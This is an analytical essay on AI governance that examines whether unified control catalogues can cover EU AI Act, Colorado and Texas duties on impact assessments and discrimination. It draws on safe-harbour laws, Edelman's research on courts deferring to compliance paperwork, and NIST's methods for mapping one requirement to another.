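Butt and colleagues estimate that the framework would replace 37 documents with 20, a reduction of 45.9%, in a transport system that spans vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud. For smaller systems, the estimated reduction ranges from 25% to 50%. These calculations use invented systems, and the 37 documents are the researchers' own list of what a company would otherwise write. If the baseline were 33 or 41 documents, the reduction would be 39.4% or 51.2%.

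The quality of the mapping is less certain than these figures suggest. The paper's own software confirmed that every obligation leads to a control and every control to a document, but no outside experts have checked whether the links are right. Some look wrong. The catalogue cites ISO/IEC 42001 controls numbered up to A.18, but the standard's list ends at A.10, so a link can pass the software check and still point to a control that doesn't exist.

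Merging the obligations further, into eight controls, made none of the paper's structural measures worse. But this version combined data quality with bias detection, which the paper's own rules had separated, so the measures could not detect that the merging had gone too far.

*UGAF-ITS* is weaker evidence on impact assessments than on documentation or risk management. It takes its EU obligations from Articles 8 to 15 and an annex on technical documentation, which leaves out the fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27. It treats the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence for a general control on assessing AI risks. That mapping is reasonable, but it does not show that one assessment could satisfy several laws.

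### Two larger catalogues

Two catalogues that grew out of security work now cover AI as well. Both already include controls on fairness.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, built its AI Controls Matrix on its existing catalogue for cloud services. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the matrix now has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with a 320-question assessment. The package also includes auditing guidelines and links to the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI guidance, among others.

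Bregkou reports "no gap" with the EU AI Act for 50 of the matrix's controls, a partial gap for 112 and a full gap for 85. Because these figures count the matrix's controls, they do not show how many of the Act's duties the matrix covers. Many of the gaps are for things like data-centre security, which the Act does not prescribe.

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which lists the controls in the previous version of the matrix, includes an "AI Impact Assessment" and a separate "Bias and Fairness Assessment". The matrix also has a control for data protection impact assessments. For that control, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell the auditor to take a sample of assessments, confirm that each identified the risks, and check that the organisation carried out any resulting action plans. The auditor must also verify that the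 organisation considered risks specific to AI, such as bias. This suggests that a catalogue entry can at least be used to check whether an assessment led to action, not just whether it exists. But the auditor does not have to decide whether any bias was unlawful.

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a free catalogue designed as a hub for many laws and standards. Its 2026.2 release contains 1,534 controls in 34 domains. According to the SCF Council's *SCF 2026.2 Newsletter* (2026), the Council now publishes mappings based on set theory for all the laws and frameworks the SCF covers, with two exceptions. These mappings label how each pair of requirements relates, which the Colorado appendix does not do.

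Its fairness control, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *AI TEVV Fairness & Bias Assessment*, requires mechanisms to "examine fairness and bias" in AI systems that the organisation is going to deploy. It specifies no metric, threshold or follow-up action. An employer that found its hiring tool advanced women at half the rate of men, and deployed it anyway, would still have carried out the required examination. The control is incomplete, like AC-7 before anyone has set the number of failed logon attempts allowed, and a law or regulator would have to supply the missing details.

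The framework covers impacts in several separate controls. For example, STIG Viewer's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Cost / Benefit Mapping* covers the risks and benefits of every component, including third-party software and data. STIG Viewer's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Measurement Approaches* calls for consulting industry experts, domain specialists and end users about the risks in the setting where the organisation will use the system. An organisation could combine these into an impact assessment, but it would have to check the relevant law to know what the assessment must contain.

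### Reasonable care as the sum of the controls

The Colorado appendix has no row for reasonable care, but a defender of the single catalogue has a good reply. Reasonable care is a standard for judging a company's activities, so the company cannot perform it as a separate task. To decide whether a lender had taken reasonable care, a court would ask whether the lender tested its model, what it found, who saw the results and what they did about them. A company with the right controls would have records of all this. On this view, the controls together show reasonable care, and a separate control for it would add nothing.

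The 2024 Act's presumption of reasonable care gave this argument some support, because the Attorney General could make rules on what the presumption required. Those rules could have turned much of the standard into a definite list of steps, which a catalogue could have included.

A control can also include a standard of reasonableness. STIG Viewer's *Adequate Protections For AI & Autonomous Technologies*, a control from the Secure Controls Framework, calls for "reasonable security, compliance and resilience protections" in proportion to the assessed risks. Assessors would have to judge what is reasonable, but they already make similar judgements about least privilege.

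The reply is more convincing about evidence than about compliance. A lender could test its model, find that it rejects older applicants far more often, record a plan to investigate within two years, and keep using the model. It may then have a record for every control and still not have been careful. Counting the controls would not show whether it had been, because the Unified Control Framework has no measure of whether they have reduced the risk enough. The Attorney General could have rebutted the presumption in such a case.

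A defender could accept this and still keep the single catalogue. The appendix would gain a row for reasonable care, linked to all the relevant controls, with a note that they are evidence of care but do not establish it. Companies would do no extra work and keep the savings from shared controls. But governance software could no longer report the Act as fully covered just because every control was complete.

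## The case that impacts and discrimination cannot be catalogued

Some critics think catalogues have a deeper problem than the lack of an entry for reasonable care. Researchers who study impact assessments argue that a fixed list of impacts leaves out harms that nobody thought to list. Legal scholars argue that discrimination law deliberately has no general test. Sociologists of law argue that companies turn legal duties into paperwork, which courts then accept as compliance. These arguments are independent, so a catalogue could meet one objection and still fail on another.

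### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish impacts from harms. If a factory pollutes a river and a child falls ill, the illness is the harm. An environmental assessment would measure the pollutant in the water and compare it with the level expected without the factory. That measurement is the impact, and it stands in for the harm. Somebody has to choose which measurements to use, and Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, call this an ethical choice because it puts some communities and concerns ahead of others.

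In AI, the available tools influence which groups a discrimination test covers. Metcalf and colleagues observe that American research on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on groups protected by Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Colorado's 2024 Act also covered age, disability and limited proficiency in English. A lender that tested its model only for the Title VII groups could have produced a thorough report without learning how the model treated applicants who speak little English.

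An accurate measurement can also miss the harm. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania adopted a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate in person. The tool predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Both depend on whom people report and how officials respond, so the tool can reproduce existing bias, as the writer Virginia Eubanks has argued. A control that required accurate predictions would not reveal this bias, because the tool could reproduce it and still predict both events very well.

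Metcalf and colleagues' other main example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility worked from the internationally recognised list of rights. Metcalf and colleagues say its report mentioned genocide only twice and never mentioned the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. This is weaker evidence against lists than the Allegheny case, because the list included security and freedom from torture, which mass violence violates. The omission may have happened more because no outside body oversaw the assessment or could order Facebook to act on it.

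More generally, Metcalf and colleagues argue that it is hard to know whether an assessment is complete. It is complete if it detects the possible harms, but the assessment is also the means of detecting them. They call this problem the "assessor's regress". They argue that a regulator cannot end the regress by issuing a list, because the regulator knows too little about the system and the people affected, and that a company cannot end it alone, because the company would be judging its own work by its own measures. They propose that affected people and experts from several fields agree on what to measure, and that a body with the power to demand changes judge the result.

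A catalogue could require much of the work of identifying impacts. A control could require a company to consult people affected by its system, record every harm they raise, and either measure each one or explain in writing why it has not. An assessor could check the records and interview the people consulted. The list of impacts would then be a minimum that grows with each consultation. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the research institute Data & Society, lists public consultation as one of ten components of impact assessment.

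The wording of such a control would matter. The Secure Controls Framework already calls for consulting end users, but the end users of a hiring tool are recruiters, while the people it may harm are applicants. Consultation can also be empty, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns of "ceremonies of consultation without voice". An assessor could ask whether a consultation had changed anything, but a company may have changed nothing because its design was already sound.

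A control catalogue cannot give an outside body power over a company. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposals under which a government agency would require public consultation, make developers address harmful impacts and publish parts of the assessment. A company can consult people voluntarily, but the agency's power over it has to come from a law.

The argument therefore rules out a closed list of impacts. The Canadian federal government's early assessment questionnaire came close to being one. It used scored yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision were very high. Critics cited by Metcalf and colleagues objected that an agency could complete it without explaining how its system worked. An open-ended control avoids that problem, but assessors would find it harder to apply consistently.

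### Discrimination law without a general test

The EU counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. An organisation can justify a rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Courts decide which groups to compare, how large the disadvantage must be and whether the justification is good enough.

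*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines how the EU's Court of Justice and national courts assess discrimination. It concludes that automating non-discrimination in Europe may be impossible, because the law "by design" has no fixed framework for testing AI systems. This flexibility lets courts respond to forms of disadvantage that legislators did not foresee, and it keeps companies from adjusting their systems to land just inside a published limit.

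The British case *Seymour-Smith* shows how much a finding of discrimination can depend on context. Employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. In 1999, the Court of Justice said that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. The following year, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap considerable, though the government won because it had justified the rule. An assessor applying a fixed threshold to the 1985 figures could not have reproduced this reasoning.

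Courts and agencies do use statistical rules of thumb, however. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court said that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations between expected and actual hiring would make chance a doubtful explanation. In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines that generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

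Suppose again that a hiring tool advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four-fifths, and the difference is about 2.5 standard deviations. With 50 applicants of each sex and the same rates, the ratio would still be 70%, but the difference would be about 1.8 standard deviations. The employer would then fall short on the four-fifths rule of thumb but not on the one based on standard deviations.

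A control could require both calculations and make the company investigate if either produced a suspicious figure. That would be useful, but a court would still have to decide whether the employer could justify the practice. Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistical measure as a starting point for courts and companies, and leave the interpretation to judges.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that judges' reasoning, like fairness metrics, often rests on unstated moral assumptions. A catalogue that required companies to explain their choice of metric would at least reveal some of those assumptions.

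Assessors already use judgement for least privilege, so the need for judgement does not by itself make discrimination different from security. But a company has wide discretion over its employees' access, and not over whether its reason for rejecting women more often is lawful. A rejected applicant can ask a court to decide that, and the court need not accept an assessor's finding. In practice, though, American courts have often accepted much weaker evidence than a completed assessment.

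### Paperwork that courts accept

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor, set out this problem in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination without defining it. Seron (2018) explains in a review of the book that human resources professionals filled the gap with policies, complaint procedures and compliance officers. Judges first mentioned these structures, then treated them as relevant, and eventually deferred to them. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that organisations help determine the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

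Edelman's clearest example is sexual harassment law. In 1981, an article in *Personnel Journal* told employers that they might avoid liability if they had a policy against harassment, the employee had not used the grievance procedure, and they corrected any harassment they knew about. This was not yet the law, but in 1998 the Supreme Court adopted a similar defence for hostile work environment cases. The employer has to prove that it used reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Edelman (2018) says that a policy and a complaint procedure will usually satisfy the reasonable-care requirement (*Harvard Business Review*, reposted on a blog as *How Easy is It to Win a Sexual Harassment Case at Work*). Colorado's 2024 Act likewise gave companies a presumption of reasonable care if they completed the required steps.

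The main evidence comes from court opinions. In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, taking every fiftieth one from a legal database. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure, including grievance procedures and formal evaluations. A judge "deferred" to a structure by treating it as evidence against discrimination, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate.

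In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a saleswoman did not use her employer's complaint procedure because she would have had to report the harassment to the supervisor she was accusing. The policy also did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged flaws in the procedure but ruled for the employer, stating that "any reasonable policy will do".

Edelman and a colleague later added 164 opinions from 2004, 2009 and 2014. The table shows how often judges deferred to at least one structure.

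| Period | District courts | Appeals courts |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 20–30% | None |
| 1990s | More than 35% by 1999 | Almost 30% by the middle of the decade |
| 2014 | About 70% | Nearly 50% |

The rise before 2000 is better established than the figures for 2014. The later sample averages about 55 opinions a year across both levels of court, so each 2014 percentage is probably based on a few dozen cases.

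Employees also lost more often when judges deferred. In Krieger and colleagues' analysis, each structure a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds that the employee won anything, which would reduce an otherwise even chance to one in four. The reduction was almost as large as when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether deference caused these losses. Judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. But the pattern also appeared among opinions by the same judge, and in cases where judges were not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. Another possible explanation is that some employees' lawyers never challenged the policy, which would give the judge little reason to examine it and might also indicate a weak case. Still, employers who read these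 opinions could reasonably conclude that even an ineffective policy would help them in court.

These findings may not transfer fully to AI. About 85% of the opinions involved disparate treatment and only 13% disparate impact. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, found that deference was most likely when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Anyone with the right data can observe that a model rejects older applicants more often, so a judge has less need to rely on the company's policies. But deference was also more likely when plaintiffs lacked clout, and someone rejected by software will often lack both clout and the data.

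A good catalogue might also have helped the saleswoman in *Leopold*. Guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, called for a way to complain without going through the harasser and a guarantee against retaliation. The court dismissed the guidelines as non-binding. A mandatory control could have required both safeguards, and an assessor would have found the employer's procedure deficient. Edelman's evidence is therefore strongest against controls that require a policy without specifying what would make it work.

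Paperwork requirements can also lead a company to appoint people who push for change. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces and found the broadest gains in managerial diversity where employers had made someone responsible for it. Diversity training did much less. But Krieger and colleagues note that employers often give compliance officers no real authority. A control for AI could require that a named person be able to stop a system's deployment, and an assessor could check whether that person had ever done so.

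Sociologists have applied the theory well beyond employment, including to insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene (Dobbin, *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, 2018). The legal scholar Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that companies pass their privacy duties to compliance staff, lawyers and software vendors, and that symbols of compliance then replace real protection. AI governance software could have the same effect if customers treat a completed dashboard as proof that they obeyed the law.

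More checking may not solve this. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. Metcalf and colleagues quote him on a "regress of mistrust", in which auditors are themselves audited. An assessor who confirms that a lender has a fairness-testing programme may know little more about its borrowers than the lender's compliance officer does.

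*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* applies Edelman's work directly to AI. It expects published rules, public registers and standard documentation to make AI governance look more legitimate, and warns that companies could gain this appearance of legitimacy while changing little. The paper still supports these measures because they make AI governance more predictable and easier to follow.

### Technical standards and fundamental rights in the EU

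The EU is already trying to put fundamental rights into technical standards. Its AI Act sets broad requirements and relies on harmonised standards for the details. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards at the European Commission's request, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, must address fundamental rights as well as health and safety. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that this is unique among the EU's product standards of this type and creates new challenges for the organisations that assess products. An engineer writing a standard for lifts can calculate the load at which a cable will break, but no similar calculation determines how often a benefits system may wrongly reject disabled applicants.

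Standards bodies usually avoid such questions, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). If they do so here, the company that builds the system will probably decide. If they do answer them, people with little experience of fundamental rights may make decisions that belong to legislators and courts, a concern Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Edelman's research adds another reason for caution, because companies that help write a standard also help define what counts as compliance.

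*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues for standards because, without them, every company would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare these proofs. Under the approach it describes, the law sets the required results, standards provide repeatable ways to demonstrate them, and assessors check the demonstration. This should work well for record-keeping and many tests of accuracy, but it works less well for discrimination, because no repeatable test can settle whether a gap between groups is justified.

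More specific standards could narrow the problem. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues for standards that assess robustness, meaning how well a system handles errors and changing conditions, in context. The same approach to discrimination could produce separate provisions for hiring, credit and public benefits, each drawing on the case law in its field. Separate provisions would take longer to write, and a company working in all three areas would lose some of the savings that make a single catalogue attractive.

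## The case for putting the process in the catalogue and judging results outside it

A catalogue could set out what an organisation must do and leave someone else to judge the results. Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applicants. Controls would require the employer to test the software, record any gap in results between men and women, and write down its reason for continuing to use the software. An assessor would check that the employer had done all this. If a rejected applicant sued, a court would decide whether the reason was good enough, whatever the assessor had found.

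On this middle view, a control cannot establish whether discrimination occurred, but the employer could still run each test once and show the same records to several regulators.

### Rules on technology, management and performance

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when rules about process make sense. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps, such as a lockout after three failed logins. A performance-based rule sets a result that a firm must reach or avoid, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose the method. A management-based rule requires the firm to identify hazards, plan how to reduce them, and monitor whether its measures work. Rules that require impact assessments or risk programmes are management-based.

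If firms have similar operations and stable technology, the government can find a good method and require all of them to use it. If it can measure results cheaply and accurately, it can set a target instead. Management-based rules make the most sense where neither condition holds, because firms then know far more than the government about their own risks.

American meat and poultry rules are one of their examples. Inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each processor to analyse the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each point. The processor must also decide how often to check each limit and what to do when a check fails. The department does not approve plans in advance, but its inspectors can read each processor's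 plan and records and take their own samples. A processor can break the rules by having an inadequate plan or by shipping contaminated meat, even if its plan is good.

Automated decisions about people only partly meet the conditions for management-based rules. The systems vary widely and change often, so a legislature could hardly prescribe one design for hiring, lending and insurance. But their results are partly measurable. An employer that knows its applicants' sex can calculate selection rates in minutes, though finding out whether a gap is unlawful may take a lawsuit. Contamination in meat is easier to judge, since a laboratory test can usually settle the question.

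Coglianese and Lazer's chemical-safety example supports sharing process controls between laws. Two federal agencies require firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and plan for it, one to protect workers and the other to protect the public. Their requirements overlap so much that the agencies coordinated them, and a firm can satisfy both with a single management system.

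### Recording separate verdicts

In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) proposes a shared control library for ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act that would keep their differences visible. Dhiman argues that ordinary crosswalks hide three of these differences.

The first is legal status, since only the AI Act is binding law. Dhiman says it is "a category error with liability consequences" to treat a voluntary certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, as evidence of legal compliance.

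ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, the NIST framework covers risk management over a system's life, and the AI Act covers particular systems and the companies that supply or use them. A company-wide policy on training data therefore does not show that the data for a particular model met the Act's requirements.

Finally, the three frameworks treat risk differently. Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether its intended purpose is on a list. An organisation using the NIST framework measures risk in context, and one using ISO/IEC 42001 assesses it as part of a continuing effort to improve. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's list, so a bank's system can be high-risk in law even if the bank's own measurements show little remaining risk. Dhiman would record each verdict so that a favourable internal result could not replace the legal one. The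 bank would still use one set of bias tests, decision logs and other documents for all three frameworks.

Dhiman compares the frameworks on five layers: purpose, what they govern, their idea of risk, their controls and their evidence. For example, the principle of protecting people from discrimination leads to a fairness policy, then a way of measuring bias, then the AI Act's rules on data, and finally a documented bias evaluation. But the verdicts he preserves are about how risky a system is, and his scheme has no entry for whether the bank's rejections were lawful. A supporter of the middle position would have to add one.

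The scheme is conceptual, and Dhiman has not tested it in the field. He suggests applying it to real systems and comparing it with separate compliance programmes, to see how many duplicated controls it removes and how many gaps it finds. Until someone does this, the scheme's practical benefits are uncertain.

A simple results entry for the hiring software might contain how many men and women applied and how many advanced, the employer's reason for using the software, the alternatives it considered, and the name of the person who decided to keep it. An assessor would check that these records were complete and accurate. A separate field for lawfulness would stay blank until a court or regulator had ruled, and would then show who ruled and on which version of the software.

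Some process duties require a legal judgement before a court can rule, as Colorado's 90-day reporting duty would have done. A control could require a qualified person to make a provisional judgement and record the reasons. The assessor would check that the person had done both, and the Attorney General could still disagree with the judgement.

The records also depend on data that companies may not be free to keep. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. A control should therefore require the company to save anonymous group totals before deleting the data. Otherwise, a court hearing a claim several years later may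 be unable to see how the system treated each group.

### Safe harbours in Ohio and Texas

Some safe-harbour laws already give legal protection to businesses that follow recognised frameworks. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business a defence against lawsuits over a data breach if it has created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. SP 800-53, together with its assessment volume, SP 800-53A, is one such framework. The programme's scale must suit the business's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. When NIST revises the framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

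The defence covers tort claims, such as negligence, that a failure to use reasonable security controls caused the data breach. It does not cover claims for breach of contract. A business that proves it qualifies can defeat such a tort claim even if criminals stole its customers' data.

The customer was arguing that the business had failed to take reasonable precautions. That is a claim about process, and a security catalogue is directly relevant to it. Disparate impact is different, because an employer can be liable for an unjustified gap in results between groups however carefully it tested its software. A legislature that copied Ohio's defence into discrimination law would therefore take away some claims that applicants can now win.

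The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, avoids this conflict by making intent the test. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show intent. Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, read this as eliminating disparate impact as a theory of discrimination under the Act. But the wording still lets the Attorney General use a gap between groups alongside other evidence, such as an email showing that the company wanted the gap. The provision applies only to that section of the Act, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under other laws that allow them.

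Texas also gives companies a rebuttable presumption that they used reasonable care. Unlike Colorado's 2024 presumption, it does not depend on completing any process duties. Its effect is unclear because none of the Act's prohibitions includes a duty of reasonable care.

A separate defence protects companies that discover a violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines or internal review. Only companies relying on internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI RMF, or another recognised framework. Read literally, the defence does not require the company to fix what it found, whereas Colorado's did. But the Attorney General must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time and documents how.

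The defence fits poorly with a ban on intentional discrimination, because testing can show that software rejects women more often but will rarely show that anyone intended this.

The Texas Act does not require impact assessments, but after a complaint the Attorney General can demand a description of a system's purpose, data, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. Colorado's former impact assessment covered much the same items and also included an analysis of discrimination risk. A company that kept the information Texas can demand as catalogue records could respond quickly.

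### The EU's presumption of conformity

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system built to a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". A company can use this protection when it puts a system on the market, whereas Ohio's defence helps only after someone sues.

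Authorities can still act on results when the presumption applies. Article 82 of the AI Act requires a national authority to demand corrective measures if it finds that a system that complies with the Act nevertheless presents a risk to fundamental rights. People can also sue under discrimination law. In this respect, the EU's approach is close to the middle position.

The presumption does not cover the deployer's fundamental-rights impact assessment. In its request for the standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself, such as data quality and human oversight. Article 27 requires the impact assessment, which concerns the deployer's particular use of a system. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system meeting every harmonised standard would still have to assess how its own lending might affect people.

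The 2026 amendments are unlikely to change this. They require the Commission to request standards that support a presumption of conformity with Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Section 3 includes Article 27. But these standards are for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as toys and medical devices, while Article 27 mainly concerns public services, credit and insurance.

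The same amendments accept another law's requirements as a full substitute for the AI Act's in cybersecurity, but allow only partial reuse of other work in fundamental-rights assessments. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, automatically counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. For a fundamental-rights assessment, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of a data protection assessment or copy them in, but must still complete the rest. The Commission's AI Office will also produce a questionnaire template.

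| Safe harbour | What the company must do | What it gains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Follow a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | A defence to tort claims over data breaches | Contract claims |
| Texas, framework-based defence | Discover the violation through internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework | Protection from liability under the AI Act | Claims under other discrimination laws |
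| EU | Build the system to a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited | A presumption that the system meets the requirements the standard covers | The deployer's impact assessment, and claims under discrimination law |

Most of the EU's standards are not ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one in July. It covers the quality-management system that Article 17 requires of companies that provide high-risk AI, including governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision.

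The legal effect of this first standard is not entirely clear, because Article 17 is also outside Articles 9 to 15. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes the presumption more broadly, as covering "the corresponding requirements and obligations". Providers should check the exact scope of the presumption before relying on it.

According to the same briefing, the other standards were still in development after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the bodies' national members for comment in May 2026. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters for the middle position because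 the people who write the standards help decide which questions a company can settle through process.

No court has tested the EU presumption against the Act's high-risk duties, because those duties do not begin until December 2027. No court tested Colorado's presumption or defence either, because the Attorney General never enforced the 2024 Act.

### Uncertainty for companies

Companies may object that the middle position leaves their main question unanswered. An employer that completed every control would know that it had tested its hiring software, but not whether it could legally keep using that software.

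Even Ohio's narrower question can be hard to answer. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a law firm's client alert, warned that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so a business may struggle to prove that it conforms. ZwillGen's *Data Security*, from another law firm, also said that conformity would probably be hard to prove. It raised the question of why a business would choose SP 800-53 when SP 800-171, a slimmer version, would provide the same defence. The statute partly addresses this by requiring the programme's scale to suit the business and its data, but a court would still have to decide whether a programme was adequate.

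Waiting for clearer guidance can also make compliance harder. A recital in the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the delayed standards and to delays in setting up national oversight.

Supporters can reply that the catalogue does not create the legal uncertainty, because employers already have to decide whether their hiring tests are lawful, usually with a lawyer's advice. A certificate of non-discrimination might reassure them, but it would not bind a court unless a legislature changed the law. Regulators could help more by publishing examples of justifications that they or the courts have accepted or rejected in hiring, lending and other fields.

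Good records can also expose a company to lawsuits. If an employer documents that its software rejects women more often than men, a rejected applicant may obtain the document and use it in court. Some employers might respond by testing less or describing the results vaguely. Texas's defence instead encourages testing, because it protects companies that find violations that way. It applies only to the Attorney General's cases under the Act, so applicants can still use other laws. A law that required testing and similarly limited penalties could encourage honest records without taking compensation away from the people harmed.

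### Too much weight on process

Critics of process rules worry that once a company has complete records, nobody will examine its results. Dhiman cites a substantial literature with a related complaint, that the EU AI Act relies heavily on procedure instead of substantive, continuing assessment.

Coglianese and Lazer see advantages in management-based rules but share part of this concern. They warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless regulators design the rules to ensure that they do. In their Massachusetts example, state law requires firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. But firms do not have to follow their plans, and the public cannot see them. An AI law on this model could require an employer to check whether its software discriminates but leave it free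 to ignore the findings.

A catalogue can address that problem by requiring the company to act on its findings or explain why it has not. It cannot ensure that anyone outside the company looks at the results. Meat inspectors can take samples without waiting for a customer to fall ill, but discrimination cases often depend on a complaint, and a rejected applicant usually sees only their own decision. A regulator could similarly check results without a complaint by collecting selection figures every year, or by sending systems fictitious applications that differ only in sex or age. This would need staff, and Colorado's legislature budgeted for less than half of one employee to handle the extra work under its 2026 Act, which would leave little time for testing.

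Courts would also have to keep the company's process separate from its results. American judges who have deferred to anti-discrimination policies without checking whether the policies worked could easily do the same with a completed set of AI controls. A legislature could reduce this risk by providing that completing the controls is not a defence to disparate-impact claims. In disparate-treatment cases, where the employer's reasons are at issue, evidence of careful testing could still reasonably count in the employer's favour.

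## What a link between two requirements proves

People who hold any of the three positions rely on crosswalks at some point. Even those who would leave results to the courts want to know which of a law's process duties a company's existing controls already meet. A link between a control and a duty can show this only if it specifies how the two relate.

### NIST's styles of mapping

Scarfone and colleagues describe NIST's method for linking requirements. Before comparing requirements, the mapper writes down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it compares, which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. A security chief who wants to know whether one standard helps to satisfy another needs different links from an engineer who wants further reading. The mapper then chooses a style for the links.

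A bare crosswalk takes little effort to make and works well as a reading list or a first draft for a working group to refine.

A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. Its main label, "supports", applies whether the first item achieves the second wholly or partly, and alone or in combination with others. The mapper can add one of three properties:

- "Example of" means that the first item is one way to achieve the second, but an organisation could achieve the second without it.
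- "Integral to" means that the first item is a necessary part of the second.
- "Precedes" means that the organisation must achieve the first item before it can apply the second.

For example, NIST links software that manages users' identities and permissions to several SP 800-53 controls. It labels the software "integral to" managing accounts. The label for the control on information flows is "precedes", because a system must have a record of what each user may access before it can restrict where information goes. Other labels in this style cover identical wording, equivalent meaning and contradiction.

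A set-theory mapping compares the contents of two items. One can be a subset of the other, a superset of it or equal to it, or the two can intersect, meaning they overlap but each includes something the other lacks. The mapper must also state whether the comparison concerns wording, meaning or effect. NIST calls these rationales syntactic, semantic and functional.

The label on a link between two requirements can depend on the rationale, such as whether they are compared by wording or by meaning. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework both require organisations to manage identities and credentials, in almost the same words, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two items intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use those words for the same people.

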